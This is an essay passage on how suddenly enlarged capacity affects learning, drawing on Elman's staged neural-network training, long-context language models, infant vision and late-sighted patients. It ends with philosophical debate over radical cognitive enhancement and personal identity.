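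A useful mutation also takes time to spread. If it raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction s, it needs about 9.2/s generations to go from 0.01 per cent of the population to half. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years (9,200 generations) for an advantage of 0.1 per cent, and 2,300 years for an advantage of 10 per cent. Bostrom and Sandberg give these figures for a recessive mutation, which helps only people with two copies, but the figures seem to fit a mutation that helps people with a single copy. A recessive mutation would take much longer, because when it is that rare, only about one person in 100 million has two copies. This strengthens their case, since more useful mutations could still be rare.

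*Algernon's Law* says that the rule "can't be outwitted by accident". An enhancement that fits one of the exceptions avoids one general reason for pessimism, but it still needs ordinary trials to show whether it works.

### Speeding up or enlarging everything together

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought the problem of parts being tuned to one another could be avoided simply by changing them all by the same proportion. A brain would keep its balance if all its parts ran twice as fast, or if each region had twice as many neurons. Evolution could not easily have made either change, because it was limited in how fast it could make the components run and how many it could fit in. So the absence of such brains is no evidence that they would work badly.

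Another reader objected that the brain has no single clock. It keeps time by the activity of its own neurons, and it learns which events belong together partly from how close together in time they occur. If the brain were sped up, events in the outside world would still happen at their usual pace.

Suppose a brain links a sight and a sound when they arrive within 50 milliseconds of each other. If a ball hits a wall ten metres away, the sound arrives about 29 milliseconds after the light, so the brain links them. If every part of the brain ran ten times faster, the limit would shrink to 5 milliseconds and the sound would arrive too late. The person would have to relearn which sounds go with which sights, and would be disoriented in the strict sense, though perhaps only for a while. The NR2B mice suggest that changing such a limit isn't always harmful, since their memory probably improved because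 their receptors stayed open longer. But that change lengthened the limit, whereas a faster brain would shorten it.

A brain cannot double in size and keep all its proportions. If it doubles in volume and keeps its shape, it becomes about 26 per cent longer, so signals take 26 per cent more time to travel from one end to the other unless the nerve fibres also get faster. The connections are a bigger problem. If each neuron is to stay connected to the same share of the others, twice as many neurons need four times as many connections. If the number of connections per neuron stays the same instead, each neuron reaches only half as large a share of the brain.

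Healthy people's brains already vary in size, so modest differences are survivable. People with larger brains do slightly better on tests of cognitive ability. The correlation is about 0.33 in Bostrom and Sandberg's chapter and 0.4 in the 2021 version, so size accounts for about 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in scores. However, these people grew up with the brains they have. A third reader suggested approximating this in adults by enlarging the brain slightly, giving it a few years to reorganise, and then enlarging it again.

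## Learners whose capacity grows slowly and learners given it at once

Children's working memory expands over many years, and they learn to talk while it is still small. Adults have more working memory but usually find it harder to become fluent in a new language. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport suggested that children may succeed partly because their memory is small. If she was right, a mind that received its full capacity at once might learn less than one whose capacity grew slowly.

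### The "less is more" hypothesis

Newport argued that learning a language means working out what each small piece of it contributes, and that adults take in too much at once to do this easily. Suppose someone hears "unlocked", which has three pieces ("un-", "lock" and "-ed"), and sees that the event it describes involved a lock, undid something and is now over. There are seven ways to choose one or more of the pieces and seven ways to choose one or more of the event's three features, which makes 49 possible pairings. A child who catches only one piece and one feature has a single pairing to consider. That pairing will often be wrong, but over many words the correct pairings should come up more often than any particular wrong one.

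Studies of people provide only indirect evidence that starting with a small memory helps a learner. In 2001 Alan Kersten and Julie Earles found that adults learned a miniature artificial language better when they met individual words first and complex sentences later. This suggests that starting with short pieces helps, but the adults had their usual memory capacity throughout. Comparing children with adults doesn't isolate the effect of memory either, because adults already speak another language and usually spend less time on the new one. In an artificial network, a researcher can change the memory while keeping everything else the same.

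### Elman's network

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network to read a sentence one word at a time and predict the next word. The network received each new word along with a copy of the activity of its 70 internal units from the previous word. This copy was its memory of the sentence so far.

The sentences came from an invented language with a few nouns and verbs. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, and clauses could sit inside other clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". When the network trained on the full language from the start, it failed. In a sentence like "The boys who the girl chases see the dog", it might correctly predict "see" but wrongly predict "chase" after "girl", even though that verb comes right after its subject.

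Elman then tried starting with easier sentences. He trained the network on 10,000 simple sentences five times over, then on a new set in which a quarter were complex, and raised the share of complex sentences in stages until it reached 100%. The network now predicted well, even on sentences it had never seen.

Children don't get such a course. They hear complex sentences from the beginning, and they change as they grow. So Elman gave a network the full language and limited its memory instead, wiping the copied activity after every third or fourth word. At this stage the network needed 12 passes through the sentences, rather than five, to do about as well on simple sentences. He then extended the memory to four or five words, to five or six, to six or seven, and finally removed the limit. Each of these stages took only five passes, and the network ended up doing as well as the one that had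 started with easy sentences.

He explained the result in terms of what the network could learn from at each stage. Words in this language differed in grammatical category, in number, in whether a verb needed an object, and in how deeply their clause was embedded. Simple sentences involve only the first three differences, and they keep related words close together. A memory of three or four words has a similar effect, because the network can learn only from stretches short enough to fit in that memory, and the rest is noise. Once the network could tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural, it had far fewer ways to go wrong with complex sentences.

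But Elman also described how starting small can do harm. Suppose a network has to answer 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. If the trainer holds back the case where both inputs are 1, the other three cases also fit the simpler rule "answer 1 if either input is 1". The network learns that rule, and typically can't change to the right one when the trainer adds the missing case. Such networks learn by adjusting their connections in small steps and don't store old examples, so they can't return to them.

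Starting with a small capacity helps only if the easy cases follow rules that also hold for the hard ones. A verb agrees with its subject in both simple and complex sentences, so what Elman's network learned early remained useful.

### A failure to reproduce the advantage

Four years later, Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, repeated the experiment with sentences of staged difficulty and got the opposite result. They used the same kind of network and almost the same grammar, but in most versions they added limits based on meaning. For example, only dogs could bark, only people could walk something, and the only thing they could walk was a dog. They trained 20 networks in each condition and compared the best 16 from each. Starting with simple sentences never improved the results in these experiments and usually made them worse.

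Networks that started with the full language had a greater advantage when the words of an embedded clause had to make sense with the noun they described, as they nearly always do in real English. In "the dog who chased the cat barks", the chasing already suggests an animal, so the words between "dog" and "barks" help the network keep track of the subject. Rohde and Plaut concluded that these networks learn short patterns first without any help, and then use them to learn longer ones. A network that sees only simple sentences may form habits that it has to change later.

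They then looked for conditions in which starting small would help. The errors below measure how far the networks' predictions were from the ideal ones, so lower is better.

| Language | Full language first | Simple sentences first |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses unrelated, 75% of sentences complex | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| Clauses linked only by number, all complex | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| Clauses linked by number and meaning, all complex | 0.112 | 0.120 |
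| Clauses unrelated, all complex | 0.105 | 0.064 |

Only the last difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. In that language, every sentence was complex, and the embedded clause carried no information about the main clause. The network had to remember the subject through a stretch of irrelevant words, and it had no simple sentences from which to learn the basic pattern. Rohde and Plaut consider such a language very unlike natural language.

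It is still unclear why the two sets of results differ. Elman's networks started with connections close to zero, while Rohde and Plaut's started with much larger values and differed in several other settings. When Rohde and Plaut switched to settings like Elman's, their networks did far worse, which may explain why his network failed on the full language. But even with those settings, networks that started with the full language did better than those that started with simple sentences, so the settings don't explain why his staged training worked.

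The 1997 experiments also didn't limit the network's memory. Rohde and Plaut expected that limiting it would work no better, partly because they understood Elman to have found it less effective than staged sentences, though he had reported equally good final results after a longer first stage. *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999) later tested limited memory and found that it was unnecessary and became a hindrance as the language grew more like English.

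### Language models trained with growing memories

Modern language models handle long sentences better than these networks. Within its context window, a model can compare each word directly with every earlier one, so it doesn't have to rely on a single copied summary of them. This removes much of the difficulty that Elman's staged memory was meant to solve, so one might expect the benefit of staging to disappear.

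In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, teams train language models on no more than about 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence. In the first year, many teams ordered the material from easy to hard, and most gained little from it.

Limiting memory has worked somewhat better. In 2025 Masato Mita, Ryo Yoshida and Yohei Oseki trained small language models whose working memory was tightly limited at first and then grew exponentially. These models did better on grammar tests than models with no limit and models whose limit stayed fixed, so the benefit seems to come from the growth and not simply from a small memory.

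Tongyao Zhu and colleagues tried something similar at a larger scale in the same year, training models of one and three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Given the same amount of text, models with short context windows did better on standard tests than models with long ones. Models whose windows were lengthened during training kept this advantage, with gains of up to 3.7 per cent, and handled long texts as well as or better than the others.

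These gains are modest, and the models that had a long window throughout still learned the language. The result therefore supports the claim that a growing memory can make learning more efficient but isn't necessary for it, which is weaker than Elman's claim. A plausible reason for the gains is that most documents are much shorter than a long window, so developers fill the remaining space with unrelated documents, which the model has to learn to ignore.

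Short windows also save computing time. A model that compares every token with every earlier one makes about N²/2 comparisons in a window of N tokens, or 512 million for 32,000 tokens. Cutting the same text into 16 windows of 2,000 tokens reduces the total to 32 million. Zhu and colleagues reported training up to 22 per cent faster. A child may have similar practical reasons for starting with a small memory, since a growing brain uses a lot of energy, even if a small memory doesn't help the child learn.

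### Blurred early vision

Newborns also start with limited vision, seeing a blurred, low-contrast and almost colourless world. Their colour vision improves greatly in the first four to six months, and their sharpness of sight approaches an adult's sometime between six and twelve months. Researchers at Project Prakash, whose patients gain sight late, call the possible benefit of this poor early vision "adaptive initial degradation".

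A blurred photograph of a face shows no eyelashes or wrinkles, so a learner has to rely on the overall arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. Someone who sees sharp images from the start could learn to recognise faces by small details, and then have trouble when the lighting or the expression changes. People who gain sight late, through surgery, do have lasting difficulty with faces. They may have missed the blurriest stage of a newborn's vision, because their sight just after surgery, though poor, is usually sharper than a newborn's.

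Simulations reproduce part of this pattern. In 2018 Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on faces. The network trained on blurred images and then on sharp ones developed filters that covered larger areas of the image, and it recognised faces best across different amounts of blur.

The benefit is less reliable for other objects. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) trained a network to sort photographs into more than 500 categories, such as dogs and trucks. In some runs, the images started heavily blurred and gradually sharpened over the first 50 passes through the data. With black-and-white images, these networks became more accurate than networks that saw only sharp ones, and they were better at later learning finer categories, such as breeds of dog. With colour images, early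 blur made almost no difference, and all the colour networks were more accurate than the black-and-white ones. The benefit was also less apparent when the researchers used a common technique for adjusting the size of the learning steps during training.

Jinsi and colleagues point out that the black-and-white result is more relevant to infants because they see colour poorly. But colour vision matures faster than visual sharpness, so the simulation matches only part of infancy.

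Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, combined the two limitations. They trained one network on blurred, colourless images for 100 passes and then on sharp colour images for another 100, and trained a comparison network on sharp colour images throughout. They then tested both networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin texture of an elephant. The network with the infant-like start was much more likely to classify the pictures by outline, as people do. This preference disappeared when they removed the first-layer filters least sensitive to colour, less than a quarter of the total. So the network still relied on filters from the early stage, even after 100 passes with better images.

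### Missing blur or missing sight

People who gain sight late have also missed years of vision of any kind. That loss alone might explain their trouble with faces, whether or not early blur is useful. The simulations can't distinguish these explanations, because an artificial network doesn't deteriorate before training starts. They show that the order of images can matter, but not how much it contributes to the patients' difficulty.

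A third possible cause is that the patients' vision usually stays blurred after surgery. Shabat, McKyton and colleagues (2024), in *Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy*, provide good evidence against it. They tested ten adults who were born without working cone cells and have always seen a blurred, grey world. Their acuity was between about 20/200 and 20/330, worse than the average of 20/120 in the study of pointing by late-sighted patients. The ten adults still matched pictures of faces and read sentences about as well as people with normal sight did in near-darkness, where cones don't work.

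Shabat and colleagues acknowledge that, with only ten people in each group, they might have missed a real difference. The large faces and letters might also have hidden one. But the results make it unlikely that blurred sight alone causes the late-sighted patients' problems. The researchers conclude that the missing early input is the more likely cause, though the results don't show that this input had to be blurred.

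Children who had cataracts removed as infants help distinguish these possibilities. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) reports that children treated at two to six months catch up with others in sharpness of vision and sensitivity to contrast, but as adults have a permanent deficit in recognising faces by the arrangement of their features. The deficit goes unnoticed for years because this skill normally starts to appear only between the ages of five and seven.

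A missing blurred stage probably doesn't explain this. In 1999 Daphne Maurer and colleagues reported that infants treated for cataracts at first see no more sharply than newborns, and that their sight begins to improve after as little as an hour of visual experience. So these children did go through a blurred stage, only later and perhaps faster than usual. The timing or length of that stage might still matter, but visual deprivation in the first months is a simpler explanation.

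Smith and Slone suggest that the children missed the close views of faces that young infants usually get. Head-camera recordings show that babies under three months have faces in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour, mostly within two feet and with both eyes showing. By about their first birthday, this falls to about six minutes, and they see other people's hands much more. An infant treated at six months is already reaching for objects and looking around, so parents are unlikely to make up for the missed views.

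The strongest evidence that order matters comes from colour. In 2024 the Prakash group reported that children who gained sight late were much worse at recognising objects in pictures without colour, while other children did hardly any worse. Networks trained on colour images from the start had similar trouble, unlike those trained on colourless images first. Even here, the children may rely on colour simply because it is the most useful cue while their sight is still blurred. A direct test would be to give some newly sighted patients colourless images at first, perhaps through special glasses, and see whether they later do better than other patients.

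### A window longer than the training

An engineer can greatly increase a language model's capacity in an instant by lengthening its context window without retraining it. A model trained on passages of 2,048 tokens might then be given 8,192. Many models of the early 2020s produced nonsense at the longer length, even though the added text was no harder than usual, because they hadn't been trained on the signals that mark positions so far apart.

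Many language models use rotation to encode each token's position. They represent each token by lists of numbers, group the numbers into pairs, and treat each pair as an arrow on a dial. They then turn each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a model compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and so on how far apart the tokens are.

In Meta's first LLaMA models there are 64 such arrows for each comparison. The fastest turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and each subsequent arrow turns about 13 per cent more slowly. Over 2,048 tokens the fastest arrow goes round 326 times, so training covers every angle. The slowest turns by only 13.6 degrees over that length but by 54 degrees over 8,192 tokens, and the model has not learned what a difference of that size means. Of the 64 arrows, 23 don't complete a single turn in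 2,048 tokens.

A calculation with invented weights shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the model has learned to add 100 times the cosine of the slowest arrow's angle to its score for a pair of tokens, and to subtract 100 times the cosine of the second-slowest arrow's. At a distance of 2,048 tokens, the angles are 0.237 and 0.273 radians, so the two terms nearly cancel and the score rises by 0.9. At 8,192 tokens, the angles are 0.946 and 1.092, and the score rises by 12.5. Because the model turns scores into attention by taking exponentials, a rise of 0.9 multiplies the attention a token receives by about 2.5, while a rise of 12.5 multiplies it by more than 250,000, which can let one distant and possibly irrelevant token take nearly all the attention.

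### Rescaling the positions

In 2023 Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta extended a model's context window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens by dividing every position by four, so that token 6,000 counted as position 1,500. This kept every position within the range the model had seen in training. Neighbouring tokens were now only a quarter of a position apart, which was also new to the model, but networks interpolate between familiar values more easily than they handle values outside the range they were trained on.

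The measure was perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a reader as uncertain as the model is. With the longer window and no rescaling, perplexity was above 1,000. Rescaling brought it below 20 before any further training. After 200 training steps, the models predicted text better than the original model had with its original window.

A model mostly needs just the last few sentences to predict the next word, so the researchers also hid a random number in a long text and asked the models to retrieve it. Models with rescaled positions could find it anywhere in the new window after 200 training steps. When the researchers trained a model on longer texts without rescaling, the distance over which it could find the number grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens after more than 10,000 steps.

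Models extended this way scored slightly lower than before on tests with short texts, perhaps because the rescaling made neighbouring words harder to distinguish. Later in 2023, Bowen Peng and colleagues reduced this problem with a method called YaRN, which rescales mainly the slow arrows. It leaves the fast ones unchanged because they already passed through every angle during training.

By the definitions used here, the model with the unscaled window was severely disoriented. Rescaling immediately removed most of the disorientation, and further training removed the rest. The further training was a tiny fraction of the model's original training, far less in proportion than the months that late-sighted patients need to learn to correct their reach.

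### How much of a long window models use

Finding a number hidden in a long text is easy because the question and the text usually share distinctive words. NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removes this overlap. For example, the text might mention that someone lives beside the Semper Opera House, and the question might be who has been to Dresden. The two sentences share no useful words, so the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

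In one test of 13 models that were supposed to handle at least 128,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent. By this test, a large part of the models' context windows was of little use for anything but simple searches.

A model might fail at such questions because it can't find the relevant sentence or because it can't reason well with so much text present. Yufeng Du and colleagues separated these two causes in another 2025 study. They tested five models on mathematics, coding and questions about a text, and checked whether each model could repeat the relevant passage exactly. Even when a model could repeat it, performance fell by 14 to 85 per cent as the input grew longer. Performance also fell when the added material was only blank space, so distracting content can't be the whole explanation.

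The model performed better when it first repeated the relevant passage and then answered from that shorter text, though this avoids the long window instead of using it. The clerk did much the same when she treated her eight places as two lists of four.

Language models probably underuse long context windows partly because they get little practice with long distances between tokens. A window of N tokens contains N − 1 pairs of neighbours but only one pair that spans the whole window. The longer half of the possible distances accounts for only about a quarter of all pairs. Since many documents are shorter than the window, the share of meaningful long-distance pairs is smaller still. Chenxin An and colleagues argued in 2024 that this imbalance is the main reason open models often use no more than about half of the length they were trained on.

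These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may use more of their context windows. One test also can't measure how much capacity a model leaves unused, because that depends on the task. The same model may find a number anywhere in its window but fail to draw an inference from text that spans a quarter of it.

### Growing in stages and growing at once

Developers now often combine the two routes. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model mostly with a context window of about 8,000 tokens, then extended it to 128,000 in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens, or roughly 5 per cent of the model's training text. Meta moved on from each stage only after checking that the model could find facts hidden throughout its new window and had fully recovered its performance on short texts, so it evidently expected each enlargement to disrupt the model for a while.

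This schedule resembles Elman's but has a different purpose. His network seemed unable to learn the language without stages, whereas a large language model given a long window from the start would probably still learn, at greater expense. Stages are most likely to be necessary when the full input obscures the simple patterns, as in Rohde and Plaut's language made up only of complex sentences with unrelated clauses. A small memory adds little when the input contains plenty of short, easy stretches, as English does, because the learner can find them without help.

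In Chen's experiment, a suddenly enlarged context window became partly useful within 200 training steps, but only because the researchers knew exactly which signal had gone out of range and could rescale it. Without rescaling, the model gained very little from 10,000 steps. Models take much longer to learn to reason across a whole window than to search it, and those tested in 2025 had still not fully learned to do so by the end of their training.

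## A person who becomes far more intelligent

An engineer who lengthens a language model's context window mainly wants to know how soon the model can use it. A person whose intelligence grew as suddenly would also have friends, plans and memories from before the change. In *Flowers for Algernon*, Charlie Gordon starts with an intellectual disability and becomes more intelligent than the scientists who arranged his operation. He realises that the workmates he took for friends had been laughing at him, and his intelligence ends up as far above that of the teacher he loves as it was once below.

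The biological obstacles to such a change are serious, but philosophers have also asked whether it would be good for the person if it worked. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Nicholas Agar argues that it usually would not. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts some moderate enhancements, which raise abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far above those levels. His examples of radical enhancement include running a marathon in fifteen minutes and thinking a thousand times faster than anyone can now.

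### Agar's argument from memory

Agar starts from the view that a person continues to exist through overlapping memories, beliefs and desires, which philosophers call psychological continuity. The philosopher John Danaher set out the argument in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). It runs roughly as follows.

1. Memories of the events of one's own life are an essential part of one's identity.
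2. Remembering is a kind of rebuilding. The brain stores an outline of an event and fills it in with present knowledge, skills and interests.
3. Radical enhancement would change these so much that the person might no longer be able, or willing, to rebuild the old memories.
4. So radical enhancement could undermine the person's identity.

Agar claims only that this could happen, and that it would be wise to avoid the risk. He supports the second premise with the case of Ronald Reagan, who reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar suspects that the outlines of Reagan's memories of being president survived, but that he had lost the background knowledge he needed to fill them in.

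For the third premise, Danaher uses Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter* who comes from a world with sixteenth-century technology. After a series of enhancements, she can sense radio waves, operate machines by thought and switch off pain, and she cares less and less about who she used to be. Danaher points out that she has other reasons for this, since her people were backward and patriarchal. He also describes a 120-kilometre bicycle ride that he was proud of that morning, which an enhanced version of him might find too trivial to remember.

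The two cases support different conclusions because Reagan could not remember his earlier life, while Anaplian doesn't much care to remember hers. An enhanced person would be more like Anaplian, because she would have gained knowledge and could probably look up whatever she forgot. Someone who can remember her earlier life but rarely bothers to has not obviously become a different person.

The psychology is also speculative, according to the reviewer for Notre Dame, who suggests that enhancement might just as well strengthen the links between memories. People with highly superior autobiographical memory can recall ordinary days from decades ago, so a powerful memory doesn't necessarily discard what seems unimportant.

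### Whether the earlier person should want that future

Agar uses "identity" to mean both what makes someone the same person as before (the metaphysical sense) and what makes her continued existence worthwhile to her (the evaluative sense). The argument from memory could fail in the metaphysical sense and still succeed in the evaluative one. Even if Charlie were certain he would wake up after the operation with every memory intact, he could reasonably ask whether he wanted the life that followed.

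Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, gives most weight to this second question. He argues that many of the things people care about most assume human-level abilities. Readers value Jane Austen's novels for what they learn from them about human beings, and a far more intelligent being might find little in them. Given what he values now, Agar thinks it would be a mistake for him to become posthuman (having abilities far above the human range) or to become a chimpanzee, though he doesn't think either is objectively inferior. Knowing that he would be content afterwards wouldn't give him a reason to change, just as the satisfaction of the people taken over by aliens in the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* gives nobody else a reason to join them.

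Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, thinks the argument works better without the appeal to human values. He imagines a young radical who fears growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Capitalists are human too, so her reason to resist the change comes from what matters to her personally.

Davies's main test case is relationships. Agar describes two ways enhancement might end a marriage. If only one partner is enhanced, she may find their shared interests too simple, and the couple may come to resemble an adult and a child. If both are enhanced, their interests may diverge. Davies finds the second prediction poorly supported. A couple who love Bach might both lose interest in him, but they would probably still love music and could discover more complex music together. Even an unequal couple could share food, sex, travel and conversation, as long as the enhanced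 partner also had something more demanding to do.

Davies concludes that the risk to a relationship is a reason against radical enhancement, though not always a decisive one. Some people don't like who they are and would welcome the change. The benefits might also outweigh the loss, since Agar's worry applies only to enhancements powerful enough to offer large ones.

This seems right, but it means the person choosing can't rely on her later self to protect what she cares about. Danaher compares her to someone deciding whether to start smoking. The future smoker will want cigarettes more than health, so the present non-smoker has to treat that future self as an opponent. The enhanced person may see no point in preserving her old friendships. Agar adds that people generally care more about their future than their past, and the enhanced person probably will too.

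### Perpetual childhood

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord compare becoming far more intelligent to growing up. Children love hide-and-seek and climbing trees, and most of them lose these pleasures as they grow up, yet few adults wish they had stayed children. Becoming far more intelligent might likewise be good, even if a person lost some of their current interests.

Agar replies that one transition can be good even if a second is not. Danaher (2014) explains in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* that Agar defines adulthood by its role in a life. An adult has the physical, cognitive and emotional resources to make "final and decisive plans" about how to live. Childhood prepares for that stage, so a child's plans are provisional. Parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however good the child's arguments, because the future adult will be better informed and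 may reject the choice.

On this view, an adult who expects radical enhancement puts herself back in the position of a child. She should treat her marriage and her career as provisional until a better-informed self can judge them. But she doesn't know what that self will value, and she has no posthuman parents to guide her. Once enhanced, she may expect a further enhancement, which would make her new plans provisional too. If she kept upgrading without end, her plans would never be final. Agar thinks that an adult who doesn't expect enhancement is free of this problem, because no future self will overrule her.

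The argument that catch-up would never finish depends on how often the upgrades come. Suppose that, as with the clerk who sorted parcels, the gap between the capacity a person has and the capacity she uses halves every eight weeks, and that each upgrade adds 32 points to it. If the upgrades come every eight weeks, the gap just before each one is 16 points, then 24, then 28, and it approaches 32, so she falls further behind for a while and never recovers. If they come every 40 weeks, the gap shrinks to about one point before each new upgrade, so she has almost caught up every time.

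Widely spaced upgrades would therefore solve the problem of unused capacity, but not necessarily Agar's problem. The upgraded person might use her whole mind well and still be unable to settle on a plan, because she knew the next version of her might abandon it.

Danaher objects that Agar's definition of an adult nearly guarantees his conclusion. If an adult is someone whose plans no later stage may overrule, then a person awaiting enhancement can't be an adult, whatever she is like. Agar answers that his definition rests on rational capacities, and that authority over one's life follows from having them. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a present-day adult has those capacities whether or not she plans to enhance them.

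Danaher also thinks the shortage of guides would be temporary, since the first people to go through the change could help those who followed. The first volunteers would still have no guide, and their advice might be of limited use to someone who received a different enhancement.

Davies takes the danger of endless upgrading more seriously, but thinks people could manage it. He imagines an infinitely long beach that gets slightly better the further one walks. Anyone who keeps walking never enjoys it, but most people can stop and put down their towels, even though the place they choose is partly arbitrary. Agar would prefer people to stop at human adulthood, because they don't now regard it as just one more stage. Davies replies that the benefit comes from having a stable period, which need not come at the usual point. If so, perpetual childhood is a good argument against upgrading forever,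 but not against upgrading once or twice.

### Growth as a person's own ideal

A person's current values might give her reasons to change, though Agar assumes they give her reasons to stay as she is. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, claims that for most people there is some posthuman life that could be good for them. He doesn't claim that every such life would be good, and he sets aside costs, medical risks and effects on society.

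He describes the change as gradual. At first the person concentrates better, follows longer arguments and hears structure in music that she used to miss. She feels more affection for the people she loves. She still enjoys gossip magazines, though in a different way, and gets more out of Proust. She plays the saxophone in a jazz band instead of watching television for four hours a day. By her 170th birthday she has invented new forms of art and speaks a language that can express thoughts no unenhanced person could have.

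Many people already want some of these things. Someone who struggles with mathematics because she longs to understand it has an ideal beyond her present abilities, and a more capable self would fulfil that ideal rather than betray it. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2007), written in the voice of a future posthuman, asks its readers to transform themselves and "grow up". Such wishes also suggest a reply to an objection that Shores (2009) quotes from Bostrom's essay, that it would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron. Unlike a clover, a person may want very much to become wiser.

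But the story includes a loss that Bostrom treats as an improvement. The person stops spending weekends in the pub with her old friends, who talk about football, and finds new friends who discuss things that now seem more important to her. Agar could say that this is what he fears. The disagreement seems to depend on whether her present self values her old friends for their conversation, which she could replace, or for themselves.

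She may not be able to settle this by imagining the later life. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* suggests that people may be no more able to picture posthuman life realistically than chimpanzees are to understand human life. That weakens both Agar's confidence that such a life would leave out what matters and anyone's confidence that it would fulfil their ideals.

### Changing in small steps

Perhaps the danger comes from changing too quickly. Danaher suggests a series of partial changes, each keeping a strong link to the stage before. The final being would be very different from the original person, but an adult is also very different from the infant she once was.

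Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, makes a similar suggestion in reply to Aristotle. Aristotle held that people can't wish, for a friend's own sake, that the friend become a god, because the friend would no longer exist to benefit. Walker explains that this matters for consent because a patient who would not survive becoming posthuman can agree only to her own death and to the use of her body to make somebody new. Her right to alter herself would not cover that, just as it doesn't cover altering a stranger.

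Walker thinks Aristotle's argument may seem convincing partly because people picture the friend changing in an instant. If she became slightly wiser every day for decades, they might not think she had ceased to exist. On this view, which he calls gradualism, a patient could demand many small operations but not an overnight change into a posthuman.

He isn't sure that even this restriction is necessary. He imagines an island people whose babies, at two days old, turn overnight into adults who know their language and culture. It would be odd to insist that these babies had all died, and if they survive, the speed of a change can't by itself destroy a person.

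*Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog at Oxford, gives a reason to prefer slow change even when fast change would have an equally good result. A racist who changes his mind through years of reflection passes through many stages, each connected to the next by intentions and decisions. If he took a pill instead, he might become exactly the same person, but with far fewer connections to the man he was. If those connections are part of what matters in survival, he would lose something by taking the pill.

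Agar answers that gradual changes can still be bad. Sudden dementia is more frightening than slow dementia, but people have good reason to prevent both. Dementia is an imperfect comparison, because it destroys abilities and enhancement adds to them. Davies gives a better example, in which a young couple in love go into politics and, over many years, their marriage becomes an arrangement for impressing voters. They never notice a sudden change, and in the end they regard their early love as naïve. If they had foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reasons to avoid it.

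Davies concludes that how fast someone changes and how much she changes are separate questions. Agar himself has written with some approval of moving slowly towards radical enhancement, if people could still relate to their former selves, their children and their fellow citizens. Davies thinks one advantage of going slowly is that partners can influence each other's development.

Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, tries to avoid the problem by spreading enhancement over generations. Each generation would receive only a moderate enhancement beyond the last, so no adult would go through a radical change. Children would receive the improvements of earlier generations before birth or in their first years, when they have few settled values to lose and will later forget almost everything. After about the age of two, any enhancement would have to be moderate relative to the person's own starting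 point. Under this proposal, people should not take a radical step even if it is the only one available.

This meets Agar's worry about individual adults, but Brennan admits that it denies radical enhancement to nearly everyone who now wants it. He makes a possible exception for people who stayed unenhanced and later wanted to join a much more capable society, though he describes their choice as a kind of psychological euthanasia. He also accepts that humanity as a whole would lose something. The distant descendants of present-day people might take no more interest in their ancestors' lives than people now take in those of *Homo erectus*.

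### Twenty acceptable steps

An invented example shows what gradual change can and can't do within one life. Ines is a 35-year-old violin teacher who cares about her husband, her pupils, her string quartet and much else. She plans to have twenty procedures, one a year. Each will make her a little more intelligent, and new interests will then replace a tenth of what she cares about, measured by how much it matters to her. She will accept any procedure that preserves at least 85 per cent of what she cares about at the time, but would refuse one that left her with less than half.

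| Procedures so far | Her age | Kept from the previous year | Kept from age 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 41 | 90% | 53% |
| 7 | 42 | 90% | 48% |
| 14 | 49 | 90% | 23% |
| 20 | 55 | 90% | 12% |

Ines finds every step acceptable when she takes it. But if a surgeon had offered her the whole change in one operation at 35, she would have refused, because it would leave her with only 0.9^20, or 12 per cent, of what she cared about. Taking small steps only means that a different Ines makes each decision, and the result is no more acceptable to the woman who started.

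The result also depends on which of her concerns fade. Suppose her love for her husband and her pupils makes up half of the total and never weakens, while the rest changes as before. At 55 she keeps all of that half and 12 per cent of the other, or about 56 per cent of the total. The steps are as frequent as before, but her younger self could now accept the result.

Ordinary growth can change a person at the same rate. A boy of seven who replaces a tenth of his concerns each year will keep 12 per cent of them at 27. If someone told him that his adult life would involve an office, a mortgage and no tree-climbing, he might well refuse it. Yet Agar agrees that the boy would be unwise to take a pill that kept him a child for ever. Since both changes are equally gradual, something else must explain why his refusal should count for less than hers.

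Agar's reasons fit the boy fairly well. Most children want to do what adults do, even if they don't know what it involves. Adults who have been through the same change look after them, and the change eventually slows down. Ines has no such guides, and her changes may never slow down. She is also a competent judge of her life at 35, so her refusal deserves more weight than the boy's. It may still be mistaken, because she knows as little about her life at 55 as he does about his at 27. And if she wanted most at 35 to understand music far better than she could, her later self might achieve that.

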